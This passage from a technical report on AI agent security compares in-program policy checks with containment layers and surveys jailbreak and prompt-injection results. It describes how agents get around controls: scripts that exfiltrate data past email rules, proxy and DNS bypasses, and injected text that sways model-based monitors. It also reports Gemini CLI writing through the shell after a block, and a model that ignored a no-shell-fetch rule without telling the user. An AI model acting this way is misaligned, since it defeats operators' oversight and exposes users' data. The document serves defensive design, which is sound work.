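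*Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes a control of the stronger kind, in which the kernel gives the process that runs the tools a private view of the network. The process can connect only to addresses on its own machine, so anything meant for the outside has to go through a gate, even if the tool's developer forgot to add a wrapper. According to the paper, the control covers all of the confined process's network traffic but not files, shared memory or messages between local programs, which need separate restrictions.

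Where such a layer controls the resource, the agent does not need to change. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) makes this a design goal. It puts enforcement in sidecars, separate programs that run alongside each agent and handle its dealings with outside resources, so operators can change the security rules regardless of how the agent was built.

Being able to refuse a call is different from knowing when to refuse it. *Kairos* points out that even a monitor that checks every exchange can only estimate where data came from, and that nobody can fully specify the user's intentions in advance. A monitor that must decide immediately will therefore block some legitimate work or let some attacks through. This does not refute the premise, which concerns only the ability to refuse, but it is a good reason to keep the SDK-level check, which has better access to the context.

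### Why trust the outer layer?

A sceptic can ask why anyone should trust the containment layer if they cannot trust an SDK-level check to protect the software it is part of, and whether, by the same reasoning, the containment layer needs another layer around it.

An outer layer can add a good deal of code, which is a reasonable worry. AWS's Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents, uses the Mac's kernel to force an agent's actions through four checkpoints that apply the operator's rules. In Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), Marc Brooker of AWS concedes that this design requires trusting more code than its alternatives do, that this code includes complex interpreters, and that a bug in it could let an agent bypass the policy.

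In Airlock, Abdollahi and colleagues try to keep the trusted part of the system small. They put the agent in one virtual machine and the program that enforces the rules in another, and rely on the processor to isolate each from the other and from the host computer. They assume an attacker may control the agent's entire virtual machine, including its kernel. Their prototype adds or changes roughly 12,600 lines of code, but its trusted base also includes hardware, firmware and a second Linux kernel. Their threat model excludes physical attacks and the misuse of services that the policy permits.

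Any layer that protects another may itself need protection, so the operator must eventually accept some trusted base without protecting it further. The containment layer can also fail. But hostile code in the agent's program can defeat the SDK-level check without any further flaw, whereas it needs a flaw or a mistaken setting to defeat a containment layer that it cannot write to. The two layers should therefore fail for different reasons, and the benefit of having both depends heavily on how far they do.

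### When both layers fail together

Suppose, for illustration, that an SDK-level check and a containment layer each let through 1 in 100 harmful actions. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail to stop a harmful action is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000.

That result depends mostly on the failures being independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example, with ten safety techniques that each fail 1 time in 10. All ten fail together 1 time in 10 billion if their failures are independent, but 1 time in 10 if the failures are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add nothing.

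Most real systems fall somewhere in between, often because of common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several components. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, distinguishes the root cause of such a failure from the coupling factor, the property that exposes several components to it. He lists shared software, staff and procedures among the typical coupling factors. Here, one engineer might misunderstand a rule and write the same mistake into both layers.

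Suppose that a common cause of this kind breaks both layers 1 time in 500, and that otherwise they fail independently as before. The chance that both fail is then

1/500 + (499/500 × 1/10,000) ≈ 0.0021,

or about 21 in 10,000. That is 21 times the earlier figure, and the common cause accounts for 20 of the 21. Making the containment layer ten times more reliable would reduce the total only to about 20 in 10,000, whereas halving the common cause would reduce it to about 11. The second layer is still well worth having, because on the same assumptions the SDK-level check alone would fail about 120 times in 10,000.

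Agent Assembly's layers can fail together for at least two reasons. First, its SDK client, runtime, proxy and gateway all use the same library to find secrets, and that library searches for fixed text patterns. A secret in an unfamiliar format would probably get past all of them. Second, all three layers defer to one gateway for decisions, so a mistaken rule there affects all three. Sharing the code was sensible because the separate versions for each programming language had drifted apart. But the layers' failures aren't independent, so an operator can't calculate the chance that all three fail by multiplying their failure rates.

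The calculation also assumes that harmful actions are random, but attackers choose theirs. Hostile code inside the agent's program can skip the SDK-level check every time, which raises the check's failure rate against that code from 1 in 100 to 1. The combined failure rate is then at least the containment layer's 1 in 100. If an agent might run such code, the operator has to judge the containment layer as if it were the only layer.

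## How a containment layer works

A containment layer usually combines several mechanisms because each one limits a different resource. The mechanisms closest to the agent are restrictions that the operating system's kernel places on a single process, followed by containers, virtual machines, a network proxy and a separate credential store. Red Hat (2026) reports that, among the teams it works with, those that deploy agents safely design each layer assuming that an attacker has already broken through the one above it.

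### Restrictions in the kernel

Linux has three main tools for restricting what a process can do through system calls.

Seccomp filters system calls by their number and simple arguments. A launcher installs the filter before the agent starts, and every program the agent starts inherits it and cannot remove it. Seccomp works best for calls that an agent never needs. OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source runtime for confining agents, uses it to block 21 calls outright. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* explains that some of these calls, such as `mount`, can help a process escape from a container, while others, such as `ptrace`, let one process inspect another. Seccomp can't filter `open()` by file name, because the call passes the name as a pointer to memory, which the filter cannot follow.

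Landlock limits a process to a list of paths, with separate permissions for reading and writing. Under OpenShell's default policy, the agent can read system directories, write to its working directory and a temporary directory, and access no other paths. It therefore cannot replace a system program or read the keys in a user's home directory. If OpenShell cannot apply some of the operator's path rules, it may skip them, log a serious warning and start the agent anyway. Operators can prevent this with a stricter setting that makes OpenShell refuse to start the agent.

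The third tool is eBPF, which ActPlane uses to apply rules that depend on earlier events. ActPlane's kill rules act only after an operation, so a kill rule against connecting to a forbidden address may let the connection open before it ends the process. To prevent irreversible harm, the operator needs a blocking rule.

All three tools depend on the kernel working correctly. ActPlane adds about 1,800 lines of code to the kernel. Zheng and colleagues exclude ActPlane's rule compiler from the trusted base, arguing that bugs there can weaken only the agent's own rules. This seems too generous, because the same compiler translates the operator's rules before the agent starts and could mistranslate one.

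A containment layer adds little delay. With 100 ActPlane rules loaded, the median time to open a file rose from 0.58 to 13.4 microseconds, and the time to start a program rose from 248 to 317 microseconds. Managing the rules takes more work, because a program that needs a forbidden call or file will fail, and someone has to find out why.

### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives a group of processes their own files, process list and network settings, and the operator can cap their memory and processor time. An agent in a container normally cannot read the host's files or interfere with other programs on the host, and the caps stop it from using up the machine's memory or processor time.

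A container shares the host's kernel, so an attacker who takes control of that kernel controls everything on the machine. Red Hat (2026) notes that Landlock, seccomp and OpenShell's network proxy also depend on the kernel's integrity. User namespaces can reduce the damage when an agent escapes through a flaw in the container software. They map the container's administrator to an ordinary user on the host, so the escaped agent has few privileges there. NVIDIA recommends them for most Kubernetes clusters, but OpenShell leaves them off by default.

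Containers reduce speed only slightly. When Abdollahi and colleagues tested Airlock, they measured how fast two processes could exchange data through a socket. With the processes in separate containers, throughput was within 13% of the figure without containers.

A virtual machine has its own kernel. If the agent takes over that kernel, it still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and uses the processor to keep them apart. The hypervisor is a smaller target than a full kernel, especially in a microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine for running a single workload.

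The operator also has to trust the code behind the VM's virtual devices. To send network data, for example, the VM typically puts a request in shared memory and signals a program on the host, which reads the request and sends the data. That program handles input from a VM that may be hostile, so a bug in it can let code inside the VM escape. The exchange also takes time, and each VM needs memory for its own kernel.

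Strong isolation from the host does little by itself to prevent data theft. If the sales assistant ran in a virtual machine with an open network connection and a real database token, it could send the whole customer table to a stranger without attacking the hypervisor. georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* calls this the most common setup and "a false sense of security". The criticism is sound, though the post gives no figures for how common the setup is.

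### Egress control through a proxy

An egress proxy is a program outside the sandbox that makes network connections for the agent, but only to destinations on the operator's allowlist. Red Hat describes an injected instruction that gets an agent to send its environment variables, which often contain passwords, to an attacker's server. OpenShell's proxy refused the connection, and in Red Hat's testing the secrets did not leave the sandbox.

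With only a list of addresses and ports, the proxy can't distinguish reading a record from deleting one if both requests go to the same service. To apply finer rules, it has to read each request, which TLS encryption normally prevents. OpenShell therefore creates a certificate authority for each sandbox and adds it to the authorities that the sandbox's programs trust. The proxy can then pose as the destination, decrypt the request, check it and encrypt it again for the real service.

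The proxy is a valuable target because it handles decrypted traffic, and it has to parse whatever the agent sends. It also needs upkeep, since the operator must add each new service to its list. Some services require a client to identify itself with its own certificate, which fails if the proxy decrypts the connection. The operator can exempt these services, but the proxy then relays their traffic without reading it.

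A proxy or gateway contains an agent only if the agent has no other way to reach the network. Suppose the sales assistant's proxy permits only the database and the mail service, but the company directs traffic to it with an environment variable, which hostile code can ignore. A malicious package can send data straight to an attacker's server, even if the allowlist is correct, and the proxy's log won't show the transfer. A proxy that handles web requests but not DNS lookups, the queries that turn names into addresses, has the same weakness, because a program can hide data in the name it looks up.

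The operator therefore has to close the other routes. One way is a firewall rule, enforced outside the sandbox, that drops all traffic except connections to the proxy. Another is to give the sandbox no network interface, only a private channel to the proxy. Removing the interface avoids the risk that a wrong or incomplete firewall rule leaves a direct route open.

### Credentials the agent never holds

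An agent that has a credential, such as a password, token or key, can send it to someone else, who can then use it from another machine long after the sandbox is gone. Keeping the credential outside the sandbox prevents this. OpenShell gives the agent a meaningless placeholder string instead. When the agent sends a request containing the placeholder, the proxy replaces it with the real credential, but only if the operator has approved the destination for that credential. OpenShell handles the key the agent uses to call its own language model the same way.

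A thief who copies the placeholder gets nothing useful. The agent can still use the credential through approved requests, so the token's permissions matter as much as before. If the agent finds a network route that bypasses the proxy, it has no credentials to use there, but it can still send out any data it has already read.

The operator has to trust the proxy with the real credentials and trust the approved services not to reveal them. Abdollahi and colleagues note that a service might repeat a request's headers in its reply, which would give the agent the real token. They suggest using credentials that work only for their rightful holder, such as tokens bound to a particular connection.

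The main drawback is limited compatibility. The proxy has to read a request to replace the placeholder, so by default OpenShell rejects credentials on connections it cannot inspect. NVIDIA allows exceptions but advises keeping them rare. If a service requires its credential in the body of a request instead of a header, the operator must enable a separate setting.

### One request through OpenShell

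Suppose the company runs the sales assistant in OpenShell, using Docker containers. The assistant has written its third-quarter report, and the SDK-level check has approved the email to the leadership team. The mail function now has to contact the mail service.

When the company created the sandbox, it supplied a policy and the real mail token through OpenShell's gateway. The gateway launched a supervisor, which runs in its own container and makes the decisions for this one agent. A small unprivileged process in a second container, called the broker, started the agent under seccomp and Landlock restrictions. The policy lets the Python interpreter connect to the mail service but allows only requests that send a message.

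When the mail function calls `connect()`, the seccomp filter traps the call, and the broker forwards it to the supervisor over a private channel. The trap works regardless of which library or proxy settings the mail function uses, which is why NVIDIA can say that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex run in OpenShell without code changes.

The supervisor compares the destination, the port and the calling program with its policy. It identifies the program partly by a hash, which it records the first time the program runs. If the file changes later, the supervisor refuses the connection. This stops the agent from replacing an approved program with its own, but it doesn't detect a program that was already malicious when OpenShell recorded the hash. The supervisor also can't distinguish between pieces of code inside one program. Here the approved program is the Python interpreter, so a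 malicious package that the assistant imports has the same identity as the mail function.

If the policy allows the connection, the supervisor looks up the service's address itself. It always refuses certain internal addresses, including the one where a cloud machine gets its own credentials. Otherwise, an attacker could reach an internal service by pointing an approved name at its address.

The supervisor next decrypts the request and checks what action it would trigger in the mail service. If the policy has no rules about requests, OpenShell allows any request to an approved destination. If it does have such rules, the default mode is `audit`, in which the supervisor logs violations but still forwards the requests. NVIDIA recommends starting in this mode to test the rules, then switching to `enforce` so that the supervisor blocks violations.

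After the message passes the checks, the supervisor replaces the placeholder that the assistant put in the request with the real mail token. The supervisor then opens its own connection to the mail service, sends the request and relays the reply to the mail function. The assistant never holds the token or has its own network connection.

OpenShell adds an outer layer of network isolation in case a system call gets past the seccomp filter. With Docker, it disables networking for the agent's container and leaves only a private socket to the supervisor, so the call has no network to use. With virtual machines, it gives each machine no network device. On Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines, it relies on a network policy. That policy works only if the cluster's networking software enforces it, which NVIDIA tells operators to verify.

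If the agent tries to reach a service outside its policy, the supervisor blocks the connection and shows the request to an operator. Approving the request adds the destination to the policy for as long as the sandbox exists, so a hasty approval can do lasting damage. According to NVIDIA, operators can change network rules and credentials while the agent runs, but OpenShell fixes the file and process restrictions when it creates the sandbox.

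Where the supervisor runs may depend on the version. NVIDIA has also published a description, apparently of an earlier design, in which the supervisor runs inside the sandbox's workload. In that design, an agent that broke out of its restricted process would be much closer to the program enforcing its limits. In the current design, the agent and the supervisor run separately, but they still share a kernel when Docker runs both on one machine.

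### Airlock's separate virtual machine

Airlock removes the shared kernel by putting the agent and the supervisor in separate virtual machines. Both are confidential virtual machines, so the hardware protects their memory and processor state even from the host's operating system and hypervisor. An agent that escaped to the host could not use it to read the supervisor's memory or change the supervisor's rules.

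Abdollahi and colleagues built Airlock by splitting OpenShell between two virtual machines (VMs). The agent and the broker run in a workload VM, while the supervisor, the gateway and the real credentials are in the Airlock VM. The workload VM has two virtual devices for outside access, one for sockets and one for files. Both pass requests through memory that only the two VMs share. A small piece of trusted firmware sets up this memory and prevents the workload VM from sharing memory with the host. Neither the agent nor the host can change that arrangement afterwards.

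If the sales assistant took control of its VM's kernel, it could disable the seccomp filter and replace the broker. It could then send the supervisor any request, but the supervisor would still check each one against the policy, so the assistant could reach only the mail service and the database, as before.

In ordinary OpenShell, Landlock restricts the agent's file access from inside the sandbox. Airlock adds a file monitor in the Airlock VM, which checks file requests from every process in the workload VM, including the broker. The monitor's rules can differ between users, but it relies on the workload VM's kernel to identify the user making each request. An agent that controlled the kernel could misreport the user, and could then presumably access any file that at least one user in the VM is allowed to access. The monitor can therefore reliably enforce only the limits that apply to the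 VM as a whole.

The design assumes that the trusted hardware, firmware and software work correctly, even when the agent sends hostile requests, and that the workload VM has no other usable network or storage device. The user must choose a suitable policy and deliver it securely. Someone must also check a signed report from the hardware to verify that the right software started, although this check cannot rule out a later compromise.

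Under these assumptions, Abdollahi and colleagues give four guarantees:

1. **Policy enforcement.** File and network requests remain subject to the policy even after the agent takes over its VM.
2. **Credential isolation.** The agent cannot directly read credentials in the Airlock VM, which uses them only for requests the policy approves.
3. **Channel protection.** The host cannot read or alter what the two VMs send each other, or impersonate either of them.
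4. **Audit integrity.** The agent cannot prevent or alter the Airlock VM's log, and earlier entries survive even if the Airlock VM itself falls.

Airlock copies its log to an outside ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones, so the log can remain available after the Airlock VM is gone. A new encrypted web connection must wait until the ledger has recorded it. File accesses do not wait, so an attacker who took over the Airlock VM could erase the last few seconds of file access records.

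The guarantees do not cover denial of service or hidden channels such as timing. The host still decides when each VM runs, so a malicious host could stop the agent or its supervisor.

### The cost of Airlock and ActPlane

Airlock's speed is hard to judge because, when Abdollahi and colleagues tested it, no commercial processor had the Arm security features it needs. They used a Radxa development board and software that imitates the missing hardware. They expect lower overhead on real hardware but could not measure it.

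The largest loss was in socket throughput. Airlock moved 4.1 to 13.5 gigabits per second between its two VMs, 51–70% less than two processes achieved within one VM. A 64-byte message and its reply took 30.9 microseconds, slightly faster than the 35.3 in a single VM, but a 256-kilobyte exchange took more than twice as long as in a single VM. Even the slowest throughput was higher than the board's 2.5-gigabit network connection could carry, so the loss would matter less for downloads than for traffic between the VMs.

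Most file operations slowed by no more than 14%. The exception was a program that saved each small write to disk before continuing. Its throughput fell by 35%, and its typical wait rose to 2.5 times the baseline.

To measure the delay a user would notice, Abdollahi and colleagues ran 12 tasks six times each with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Tasks took 85.7 seconds on average with ordinary OpenShell in one VM and 91.4 seconds with Airlock, an increase of 7%. Time spent on the local machine rose by 33%, but the agent spent most of each task waiting for its language model. Turning on the outside ledger raised the average to 95.0 seconds, about 11% more than ordinary OpenShell.

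The totals contain some noise. Tasks that mainly used the disk finished 4% sooner with Airlock, apparently because the agent happened to take fewer steps in those runs. The test also did not check whether the agent's answers were correct.

ActPlane's overhead of 1.9–8.4% and Airlock's loss of 51–70% measure different things. Zheng and colleagues timed complete jobs with ActPlane's rules loaded but none triggered. With 32 rules, a replay of an agent's tool actions took 1.9% longer and a build of the Linux kernel took 6.5% longer. With 100 rules, the kernel build took up to 8.4% longer. Airlock's figure is the loss on one internal connection, which an agent uses for only part of its work.

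| | Airlock, socket test | Airlock, agent tasks | ActPlane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 51–70% less throughput | 7% more time, or 11% with the ledger | 1.9–8.4% more time |
| Baseline | Two processes in one VM | OpenShell in one VM | No ActPlane |
| Machine | Arm board imitating missing hardware | Arm board imitating missing hardware | Intel computer with 24 cores |
| Rules survive if the agent controls its kernel | Yes | Yes | No |

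Airlock's 7% overhead and ActPlane's 1.9% are the most comparable figures, since both measure the slowdown in an agent's work. But Airlock's figure covers only the overhead added by moving from OpenShell to a stronger sandbox, while ActPlane's is measured against ordinary execution. The two systems also protect against different attackers, so a company cannot choose between them on speed alone.

### A scale from cooperative to structural enforcement

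The 0 to 4 scale that TechRadar's columnist recommended comes from the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a public project that began in March 2026. The taxonomy divides a sandbox into seven layers: isolation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. Each layer gets separate scores for strength and for how fine-grained its rules are. A fuller version, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, defines the strength levels and lists typical mechanisms for each layer.

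| Strength | Level | What it means | Example for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing enforces a limit | Open access |
| 1 | Cooperative | The agent's process can ignore or undo the limit | A proxy address in an environment variable |
| 2 | Software-enforced | A separate program enforces a limit that the agent cannot bypass from inside but the operator can change | A proxy that receives all traffic through a forced redirect |
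| 3 | Kernel-enforced | The kernel enforces a limit that nobody can loosen during the session | A kernel filter on addresses and ports |
| 4 | Structural | The resource does not exist inside the sandbox | No network interface |

The division between 1 and 2 is the most useful part of the scale. A sophisticated proxy still scores 1 if the agent can bypass it by opening a socket. A list of forbidden shell commands also scores 1, because an agent can put the same action in a script.

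Scoring each layer separately also shows where protection is uneven. In the post, georgebuilds gives E2B, a cloud service that runs agents in microVMs, a 4 for isolation from the host but a 1 for credentials, because the agent can read its secrets from environment variables. georgebuilds suggests combining products and taking the higher score at each layer. This is a reasonable way to find gaps, but it assumes the products work together without opening a new route between them.

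The higher levels are less convincing because they mix how hard a limit is for the agent to bypass with whether the operator can change it. Airlock keeps OpenShell's supervisor, whose network rules an operator can update during a session, so on a strict reading those rules would score 2. A Landlock restriction would score 3, although an agent that took over its own kernel could defeat Landlock and still face Airlock's supervisor. The taxonomy is also inconsistent about this, giving a 3 to iptables, a standard Linux firewall whose rules an administrator can change at any time.

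A layer may need more than one score, as OpenShell shows. With Docker, the agent's container has no network interface, so the agent reaches approved services through the supervisor. The missing interface scores 4 because it is a structural barrier to bypassing the supervisor, but the rules the supervisor uses to decide what to allow score 2.

The published scores also need some caution because, according to TechRadar's columnist, nearly all of them come from product documentation, not tests. Under the taxonomy, a score of 3 or more should ideally involve running the sandbox and trying to bypass it. The columnist also tried to use only public disclosures to score the sandbox from which OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's systems, but found too little information for most of the layers.

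## When the model is jailbroken

A jailbreak can change what the model requests, but unlike a bypass, it doesn't stop the SDK-level check from running. Someone who jailbreaks the sales assistant may get its model to try to email customer records to a stranger, but that request is still a tool call, so the harness runs the check on it. The check doesn't depend on the model's good behaviour, so it blocks the call as it would have before the jailbreak.

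The same applies to prompt injection, though an attacker often gains more from it. A jailbreak usually comes from the user, who already has some permissions. If a salesperson jailbreaks the assistant and the check verifies who is asking, they still get only the records a salesperson may read. An injected instruction comes from an outsider, but the model follows it with the salesperson's permissions.

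Rules that exist only in the prompt give no such protection. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses coding agents as if they were operating systems and applies Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor to common defences. Rules in a system prompt fail all three, because the model may ignore them, injected text can override them, and nobody can verify their effect in advance.

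A jailbroken model can still get past the check if, for example, it can run code that takes an unchecked route, change the harness's settings, or persuade a check that is itself a model to allow the action.

### The sales assistant in four designs

How far a jailbreak gets depends largely on whether the model can run code or only use fixed tools, and on whether the policy check is deterministic or model-based. A deterministic check applies written rules and always gives the same result for the same call and history. A model-based check uses a second model to judge the call.

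The table shows what happens in each design if a jailbroken sales assistant tries to send the customer table to a stranger.

| | Deterministic check | Model-based check |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tools: database query and email | The check refuses the email, and the model has no other route | The check examines the email but may approve it |
| Code execution: the same tools plus a Python interpreter | The check refuses the email, but a script can send the data another way | The check may approve the email, and a script can also send the data another way |

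Suppose an agent has fixed tools and a deterministic check that enforces Errico's rule, which forbids email to an outside address once the session has accessed personal data. The jailbroken model queries the customer table, which its user may read, and then requests an email to an outside address. The check compares the recipient's address with the company's domains and blocks the email. Rewording the message or trying repeatedly doesn't change the address or the record of what the session has read. This protection requires a correct rule and tools that cannot run code hidden in their arguments. It also covers only what the rule forbids, so the model could still email false sales figures to the leadership team.

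Suppose the company finds this rule too strict, because sales staff often have good reason to email customers. It replaces the rule with a second model that judges whether each email fits the user's request. No email bypasses this check, but a misleading description of the recipient could lead the second model to approve the message. The company could limit the damage by keeping a fixed rule for the worst cases, such as emails containing bulk customer data.

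In the third design, the company keeps the deterministic check and adds a Python interpreter so that the assistant can draw charts. The check therefore allows the assistant to run a script, which opens its own connection and sends the customer table to the stranger. The email rule is still in place but doesn't apply to this connection, so only a limit outside the agent's program can stop the transfer.

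Li and colleagues observed a similar workaround in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, without any jailbreak. Its file tool blocks writes outside the project folder, but its shell tool could write there. In all five runs with a real model, the model wrote the file through the shell, and in four of them it did so after the file tool had blocked the write. By contrast, Codex CLI's default mode restricts writes with a sandbox in the kernel.

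An agent that can write files may also be able to change its own settings. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI could each edit their own settings file when run in their most permissive mode. They did not show that the programs adopted the changes. Even so, an agent belongs in the table's top row only if none of its tools can alter the harness or its policy.

The fourth design combines code execution with a model-based check. Judging a script is harder than judging an email, because the second model has to predict what the jailbroken model's code will do. One mistaken approval can permit any number of actions. A containment layer can still block the script's own connections, but it will let an approved email through unless its rules also restrict recipients.

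### What a model-based monitor receives

Model-based monitors are attractive because they can weigh circumstances that nobody wrote a rule for. Li and colleagues tested two monitors already in use, the one in Claude Code's auto mode and the reviewer in Codex CLI, running both on OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol.

Li and colleagues replaced the model's answer with five kinds of failure, such as an empty reply or a dropped connection. Both monitors blocked the action every time, after one to three minutes of retries. They also rarely obstructed harmless work. Codex CLI's reviewer approved all 30 harmless actions it received, and Claude Code's monitor approved 14 of 15.

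Both monitors are vulnerable through their inputs. Each receives the text of the proposed action, which the agent wrote. Codex CLI's reviewer also receives the agent's justification for the action and the output of tools, which may include an attacker's words. A jailbroken agent can therefore try to persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and a document containing injected instructions can reach both the agent and the reviewer. The reviewer's verdict also goes into a file that the agent can write to.

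Li and colleagues' experiment shows that an attacker's text can reach the monitor. It does not show how often that text would succeed, because they did not try to persuade either monitor to approve something harmful. The finding is still a good reason not to treat the agent and the monitor as independent. Text that misleads the agent is more likely than random text to mislead the monitor, especially if both run on the same model.

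An operator could withhold the agent's justification and the tool output from the monitor. This would remove two ways to influence the monitor, but also some of the context that makes it useful. The monitor would still have to read the proposed action. It would be safer to let the monitor refuse actions that the fixed rules allow, but never approve actions that they forbid. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) proposes a core for this purpose that checks every tool call before and after it runs, and that nothing the agent writes can alter.

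### Measured resistance to prompt injection

Recent models resist prompt injection much better than older ones, but the results depend heavily on the setting and on how many attempts the attacker gets.

The security firm Gray Swan runs a public competition to find prompt injection attacks that work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios covering tool use, coding and operating a computer. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

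Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, uses a later benchmark that Gray Swan built with government institutes and model developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. An attacker had a 0.2% chance of success against Opus 5 with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its rivals through their public services, which may have included safeguards. But the attacks were a fixed set that nobody had adapted to Opus 5.

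An operator cannot calculate the effect of repeated attempts from the single-attempt rate alone. If 15 attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol were independent, a 3.1% success rate per attempt would give the attacker a 38% chance of at least one success. The measured figure was about half that, though still more than six times the single-attempt rate. It was probably lower because nearly every attack fails in some scenarios, while other scenarios are easy to attack.

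Anthropic also ran three tests with more persistent attackers. In the coding test, an automated attacker had practised on earlier models in the same scenarios. In the computer-use test, where the model operates a graphical interface, the attacker trained directly on the test cases. The browser test used attacks by professional testers. The table gives the results for Opus 5 with extended reasoning.

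| Setting | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios breached, no safeguards | Scenarios breached, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 200 | 0.56% | 13 | 4 |
| Computer use | 14 | 200 | 0.54% | 1 | 1 |
| Browser | 129 | 10 | 3.70% | 11 | 0 |

In coding, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker breached a third of the scenarios at least once. The second figure matters more to an operator whose agent faces the same attacker repeatedly. Anthropic argues that real attackers are usually at a disadvantage compared with its testers, because they don't know the exact setup and they risk detection with each attempt.

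The safeguards in the coding and computer-use tests were probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The browser test used auto mode, which adds a classifier that can block the agent's actions. Anthropic describes the two as failing independently because probes inspect the agent's inputs and the classifier inspects its actions. The design is sensible, but the attacker's text may influence both. Probes also don't always help much. For Claude Mythos 5 in the coding test, they reduced successful attempts only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of breached scenarios rose from 8 to 11.

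The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is based on the last row of the table. No breaches in 129 scenarios is an excellent result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real ones, the true breach rate could still be about 2%. The article also notes that OpenAI admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

A model that resists attacks in one setting may not resist them in another. When Mythos 5 ran without safeguards, 0.45% of attempts succeeded in the coding test, compared with 29.7% in the browser test. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) found the opposite pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None of 140 handwritten attacks succeeded in multi-step browser tasks, but attacks on the same models in a coding benchmark succeeded up to 100% of the time. Saban suggests that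 developers have hardened their models mainly for the browser, where attacks have been most common.

The number of attempts can matter just as much. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it still reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that, overall, sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards about half the time with ten attempts.

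### Measured resistance to jailbreaks

Some harmful requests succeed without a jailbreak. Anthropic tested Opus 5 in Claude Code on 61 malicious requests, running each ten times without the additional safeguards it may use in deployment. The model refused 89%.

Jailbreaks have become harder to find. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. Davies's talk *State of Jailbreaks*, probably based on the same comparison, gives the times as ten minutes and seven hours. According to both sources, testers eventually got past every system's safeguards. Davies also found only a weak correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks, so operators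 should not expect a more capable model to be safer for that reason alone.

In 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak (a single method that works across many requests) for GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-turn agentic requests. CybersecAsia reports that the testers found it within hours and that OpenAI added further detection systems to GPT-5.6.

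OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, seems considerably more resistant. It refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Three outside firms tested an earlier version of Opus 5 and its safeguards on a set of prohibited cyber tasks. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one task, using prompts that Anthropic does not expect to work widely. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 150 attempts per task and also completed none. Anthropic still says it does not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report finds that technical safeguards are improving, but attackers can still get around them.

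Many of these jailbreak tests concern help with cyberattacks, which model developers work hard to prevent. The model's training may not cover a company's own rules, such as a ban on emailing customer lists. An operator therefore cannot use a 91.5% refusal rate to estimate how often the sales assistant will obey company policy.

### Jailbroken, mistaken and overreaching models

A containment layer applies the same limits whether an attacker has jailbroken the model, the model makes a mistake, or it overreaches while trying to finish its task. Anthropic found examples of overreach when it monitored its staff's use of Opus 5 and earlier versions. Fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses involved attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and Anthropic says these attempts served the user's task rather than the model's own goal.

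In one case, the model had instructions not to fetch web pages with shell commands, but nothing else prevented it from doing so. When its web tool could not retrieve a page, it reasoned that the rule did not really apply, fetched the page from the shell and did not tell the user. In another case, an earlier version tried to get around a sandbox's network restrictions to search the web. The request failed regardless of the model's reasoning, because the sandbox did not have the weakness the model was trying to use.

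A containment layer is easier to test than a model. In some of their experiments, Li and colleagues replaced the model with a script that issued tool calls, to test whether the harness would block an action whatever a model might choose. One scripted run can show whether a particular route is open in that version and configuration. Real models vary between runs, so the same result in five out of five runs is consistent with a true rate as low as 57%.

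A refusal does not show why the agent made the request, and the right response depends on the reason. A mistaken agent needs an explanation, which is why ActPlane's agents corrected themselves far more often when they received one. If the agent is jailbroken, the same explanation could help the attacker find another route, so ending the session would be better. If the agent is overreaching, a person may need to decide whether the task justifies more access. When Claude Code's monitor wrongly refused a harmless action, its message added that the agent could try another tool, which is useful advice if the agent is mistaken but risky if it is jailbroken.

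The limits also apply to an agent that is working properly, so the sales assistant cannot contact a new supplier's website until someone adds the site to the allowlist.

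## When a software dependency is compromised

A malicious library runs inside the agent's program with all of the program's privileges, so unlike a jailbroken model, it does not need the harness to carry out its requests. If the sales assistant's harness imports such a library, the library can copy the company's passwords even while the model follows instructions perfectly and every tool call passes the SDK-level check.

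A compromised library may also finish stealing data before the policy check runs. The check runs only when the model requests a tool call, but Python executes a library's top-level code as soon as a program imports it, usually at start-up, before the assistant receives its first question.

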